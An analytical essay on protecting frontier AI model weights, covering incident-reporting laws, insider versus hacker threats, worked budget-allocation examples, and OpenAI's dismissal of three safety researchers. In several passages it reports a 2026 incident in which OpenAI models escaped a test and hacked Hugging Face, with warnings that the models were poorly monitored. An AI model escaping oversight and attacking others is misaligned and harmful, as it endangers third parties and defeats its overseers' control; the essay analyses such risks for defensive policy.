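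*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report model theft even if it has harmed nobody, and they expect most AI incidents to go unreported under the current laws. Their main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its role, but the state laws arguably did not require it to. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026) relays a claim that the company took ten days to tell the victim.

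British experience suggests that the wording of such laws matters a great deal. Operators of essential services in the UK must report incidents that significantly disrupt those services, but a spy who copies files usually disrupts nothing. Every reportable cyberattack on English healthcare was ransomware, whereas 36% of the attacks in CISA's advisories involved espionage. Using freedom of information requests, Ali and Hicks found 30 cyber incidents reported under the UK rules in 2024. The national cyber security agency recorded 89 serious incidents in its 2024 reporting year, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the agency's covers a wider range of organisations.

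Published results from red teams, the testers who imitate attackers, would also help by showing how often each kind of attack succeeds. Suppose testers playing a dishonest researcher reached the weights in four tests out of ten, and testers starting from outside reached them in one out of ten. Insiders would then be the bigger threat if they made more than a quarter as many attempts as outside hackers. The tests couldn't show how many employees would agree to steal.

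This kind of testing still lacks common standards. Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming as the second most cost-effective improvement the field could make. The public has seen overall security levels from the disputed reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, but not separate results for insider theft and outside hacking.

Governments could also declassify old cases. The official inquiry into the theft of Microsoft's signing key is a good model because it disclosed what investigators had failed to establish. But agencies choose which cases to release, and they may prefer those that reveal least about their methods. An anonymized count of known operations against AI companies, broken down by route, would be more useful than a few detailed cases.

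Structured forecasts could at least make experts' disagreements clearer. Experts would agree on a definition of an insider, then each give a probability for the same event, such as an insider stealing a frontier model's weights by the end of 2028. RAND's feasibility scores are a step in this direction, but they leave out how often anyone will attack. Scoring the forecasts also requires outcomes to compare them with. An organiser could ask whether prosecutors will charge someone with stealing weights. That question has a clear answer, but the experts would then be predicting which thieves get caught.

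## Dividing a security budget between insiders and hackers

A lab has to spend its security budget before anyone knows which route is likelier. No frontier lab appears to have published how it divides that budget between defending against insiders and defending against outside hackers. The nearest thing to a public figure is OpenAI's reported move of a quarter of its production engineers to security work, but that doesn't show which attackers they were working against. Economists have worked out how a defender should split its money, which depends mainly on whether attackers react to the defences.

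### Two rules for splitting the money

Some attackers will not switch routes when a lab strengthens its defenses. An employee who wants to publish the weights on principle won't take up hacking if the lab tightens its access rules, and a gang that can only hack won't start recruiting the lab's staff. Against attackers like these, a lab should keep moving money toward defending the route where the next dollar prevents more theft, until the last dollar spent on each route cuts the risk by the same amount.

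Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb applied similar reasoning to the size of the whole budget in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In their model, a company faces a fixed threat, and each extra dollar of protection helps less than the one before. The company should stop spending when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. For the two families of formulas they examined, the best budget never exceeds 1/*e*, about 37%, of the expected loss without extra protection. If losing a model would cost a lab $1 billion and the chance of theft without extra protection is 30%, the expected loss is $300 million and the ceiling is about $110 million.

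Jan Willemson later constructed examples in which the best budget exceeds Gordon and Loeb's 37% ceiling. Their calculation also covers only the company's own losses, while a stolen model could harm many other people. RAND gives a similar reason for not leaving security plans entirely to the labs, and Gekker and colleagues want public investment in protections that a company cannot justify commercially.

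A state that can both hack a lab and recruit its insiders may choose whichever is easier. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on combined effort from those whose reliability depends on the weakest contribution. In the second kind, strengthening the strongest part does not make the system more reliable. If an attacker will pick the easier route, a lab should therefore make hacking and recruiting insiders equally hard.

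Some evidence suggests that attackers switch methods when one becomes harder. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings, but that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Terrorists are only a rough parallel for spies, but a government with both hackers and recruiters should find switching at least as easy.

An attacker also has to find out which route is weaker. In *Choosing What to Protect* (2007), Vicki Bier and colleagues modelled an attacker who can see the defences and a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants most. In their model, strengthening one target made attacks on the others more likely. A spy agency can't see a lab's defences as clearly, so it may sometimes choose the harder route by mistake or use the method it knows best.

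*The Iterated Weakest Link*, by Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore, shows that a defender unsure which part of its system is weakest can reasonably spend less at first, wait for attacks and then strengthen whatever the attackers broke through. This could work well against a series of small frauds, but it is a bad plan for protecting model weights, because the first successful theft may be the only one that matters. A lab can still learn from failed attacks and from red teams.

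### Ten units to spend

The two rules give different answers even in a simple case. Suppose a lab has 10 units of money, of which it spends *x* on stopping insiders and *y* on stopping hackers. All the numbers are invented. The chance that an attempt succeeds is

- 0.3*e*^(−0.3*x*) for an insider, and
- 0.4*e*^(−0.2*y*) for a hacker.

With no security spending, insiders succeed 30% of the time and hackers 40%. Each unit spent on stopping insiders cuts their chance of success by about a quarter, and each unit spent on stopping hackers cuts theirs by about a fifth.

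If the lab expects one attempt by each route however it divides the budget, it should minimise the sum of the two chances, which is the expected number of thefts. The sum is smallest when the last bit of money has the same effect on both routes, so 0.09*e*^(−0.3*x*) = 0.08*e*^(−0.2*y*). Since *y* = 10 − *x*, this gives *x* of about 4.2 and *y* of about 5.8. Insiders then have an 8.4% chance of success and hackers 12.6%, a total of 21.0%.

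An attacker who can choose between the two routes would hack, with a 12.6% chance of success. To guard against that attacker, the lab should make the two routes equally likely to succeed, which gives *x* of about 3.4 and *y* of about 6.6. Each route then has a 10.7% chance of success.

If the lab can't tell which kind of attacker it faces, making the routes equally hard is the safer choice in this example. If the attackers don't react, this raises the expected number of thefts only slightly, from 0.210 to 0.215. If the lab instead minimises the expected number of thefts and the attacker does react, the attacker's chance of success rises from 10.7% to 12.6%.

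The equalising rule also needs less information, because the lab doesn't have to know how often each kind of attacker will try. The other rule depends heavily on those frequencies, which is a serious weakness because so little is known about them. With three hacking attempts for every insider attempt, for example, the best amount to spend on stopping insiders falls from 4.2 units to 2.0.

But the lab still has to estimate how well each defence works, and the attacker may care about more than the chance of success. A state that doesn't want to risk a recruiter's arrest might hack even when an insider is somewhat more likely to succeed. The lab could then move a little money from stopping insiders to stopping hackers, but not much, because an employee acting alone has no recruiter to protect.

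### Controls that work on both routes

Some controls, such as limits on outgoing data and servers that never release the weights, hinder both insiders and hackers. Suppose one of these costs 2 units and halves the chance of theft by each route. If the lab divides the other 8 units so that the routes are equally hard, the chance on each is 6.8%, compared with the 10.7% it could achieve without the shared control.

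| How the lab spends 10 units | Insider's chance | Hacker's chance | Chance for an attacker who picks the easier route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on hackers | 30.0% | 5.4% | 30.0% |
| 5 on insiders, 5 on hackers | 6.7% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| 4.2 on insiders, 5.8 on hackers | 8.4% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| 3.4 on insiders, 6.6 on hackers | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 2 on the shared control, 8 on hackers | 15.0% | 4.0% | 15.0% |
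| 2 on the shared control, 4 on each route | 4.5% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 on the shared control, 2.6 on insiders, 5.4 on hackers | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |

A lab that buys the shared control and spends equally on each route does better, at 9.0%, than one that splits its budget perfectly without it. This is a strong argument for buying shared controls first while the ranking of the two routes is uncertain, and security staff can agree on doing so even if they disagree about which route is likelier.

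Even after the lab buys the shared control, how it splits the rest of its budget still matters. If it spends the rest on defending against hackers, an insider still has a 15% chance of succeeding. This fits RAND's warning that strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. A lab with excellent network security and no insider programme is still vulnerable to a dishonest researcher with access.

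A shared control can also be too expensive. In this example, about 5.8 more units of ordinary spending would halve both chances, so a control with the same effect would be a bad purchase if it cost more than that. A shared control may duplicate protection the lab already has. For example, a server that never releases the weights adds little if they are already on an isolated network with strict limits on what leaves it.

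The biggest exception is an insider who can switch the control off, such as an administrator who maintains the lab's egress limits. In the last row of the table, that insider's chance would be 13.7% instead of 6.8%, higher than in the best split without the shared control, so the lab would need to spend more on checking the people who run the control.

Experts seem to value controls of this kind. When Gekker and colleagues asked them to rank AI security priorities by importance, confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Neither was among the six most cost-effective priorities, which included better sharing of information about attacks. Nothing in the top ten by importance was specifically about dishonest employees, although the paper elsewhere calls for vetting people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. These rankings cover what the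 whole field should do, so they are only a rough guide to what one lab should buy.

### Costs that don't appear in the budget

Insider controls often burden a lab more by slowing research than by using up its budget. A software update may take an engineer a few hours, but a rule that researchers can work with the weights only in a closed room slows every experiment that needs them. Compartmentalizing work also keeps researchers from hearing about projects that might help them, so they may spend time on problems their colleagues have already solved.

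Counting lost research against the budget changes the split. Suppose each unit spent on insider controls also loses the lab one unit's worth of research, while hacker controls lose it none. If 10 units must cover both the controls and the lost research, the lab can afford only about 2.4 units of insider controls and 5.1 of hacker controls, and the chance of theft on each route rises from 10.7% to 14.4%. A lab that ignored the lost research would budget 10 units but bear a total cost of 13.4.

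Monitoring also damages trust, because most of the people it flags will be innocent. If three of a lab's 3,000 employees were stealing secrets, and the monitoring software flagged 80% of thieves and 2% of everyone else, it would flag two or three thieves and about 60 honest employees. Only about 4% of the people flagged would be guilty. If investigators questioned all of them, many would remember it, and their colleagues would hear about it.

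A lab's investigators may also be quicker to suspect some employees than others. American prosecutions for economic espionage went wrong more often when the defendant had an Asian name, and a lab could make the same mistake. Many AI researchers were born in China, so a lab that treated birthplace as a warning sign would drive away people it needs and still miss thieves like Peter Williams, an Australian.

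Fear of discrimination can get in the way of security. After Leopold Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo about foreign spies, the company's human resources staff gave him a warning and called his concern about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive, according to his account in *OpenAI #8*, by the commentator thezvi. He also said OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him rather than warning him again. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

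Discouraging employees from raising concerns can also make hacking easier, because employees often know about weaknesses before managers do. According to a letter from members of Congress, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

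Suppose the lab in the example adds one more unit of insider controls, which cuts an insider's chance of success from 10.7% to 8.0%. If the new rules also make staff less willing to report problems, and a hacker's chance rises by a tenth to 11.8%, an attacker who picks the easier route is more likely to succeed than before.

### The OpenAI dismissals

The dispute over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be to separate protecting secrets from discouraging dissent. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October 2026. Two of the researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini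 (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. In a statement for NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said each had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

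OpenAI suspected three safety researchers of leaking details of model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Constantin reports that OpenAI fired them after checking their personal phones and finding auto-deleting Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Redwood had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI had let both organisations see internal records.

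The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. They said Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

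Wang's case was different. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. According to Korbak and colleagues, the company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove that access when she asked. Messages from her inbox and the executive's appeared together, so she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. If this is right, OpenAI could have avoided the problem without losing any trust by withdrawing a permission that nobody needed.

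OpenAI may well have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the information it wants to protect. But outsiders can't check whether the rules were as clear as it says, and the researchers' account of what they were told is also one-sided. Nobody has publicly accused them of taking model weights. The dispute is about ideas, so it is a better guide to the burden of protecting research secrets than of protecting a very large file.

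It is too early to say how much the firings have discouraged other employees from speaking. Korbak and colleagues wrote that people they used to work with were now afraid to speak, and Wang said the message to staff was that anyone who raised concerns could be next. They have an interest in saying so, but people are likely to become cautious when the reasons for a dismissal are unclear, even if it was fair. In July, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a public letter about pacing AI development. If far fewer signed the next one, that would be some evidence that the firings had discouraged them.

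According to NPR, an OpenAI research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company does not fire people for raising concerns, and that it "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. One of these was to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared and why that justified firing them, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

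### The case for accepting the costs

Supporters of strict controls can reply that a lab can apologise to a wrongly suspected employee, and perhaps rehire them, but cannot recall stolen weights. People outside the lab would bear much of the harm from a theft but have no say in how much inconvenience its researchers accept. Security researchers interviewed in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) thought the recorder in OpenAI's conference room showed the need for tighter controls on what employees can access.

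OpenAI also had a reasonable concern about disappearing messages, whatever its three researchers sent, because a company can't tell a careful safety discussion from a leak once the record is gone. But many people use such messages for ordinary privacy, so using them is weak evidence of wrongdoing unless the company has clearly forbidden them for work.

Good records can also protect honest employees. A reliable log of who had copied Trenchant's code might have exposed Williams much earlier and cleared the subordinate the company fired over the leak. Weak controls leave innocent people under suspicion, because everyone with access becomes a suspect after a leak.

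These arguments are strongest for controls on the systems that hold the weights. A rule that two people must approve every copy applies to everyone equally and doesn't require the lab to know what its staff believe or whom they talk to. Searching personal phones is much more intrusive and does little to stop somebody from copying a model. It might be a fair condition of employment for the 20 or so people who can move the full weights, if they agree to it in advance. For hundreds of other researchers, a lab would probably gain more security for the same loss of trust by removing their ability to copy the weights.
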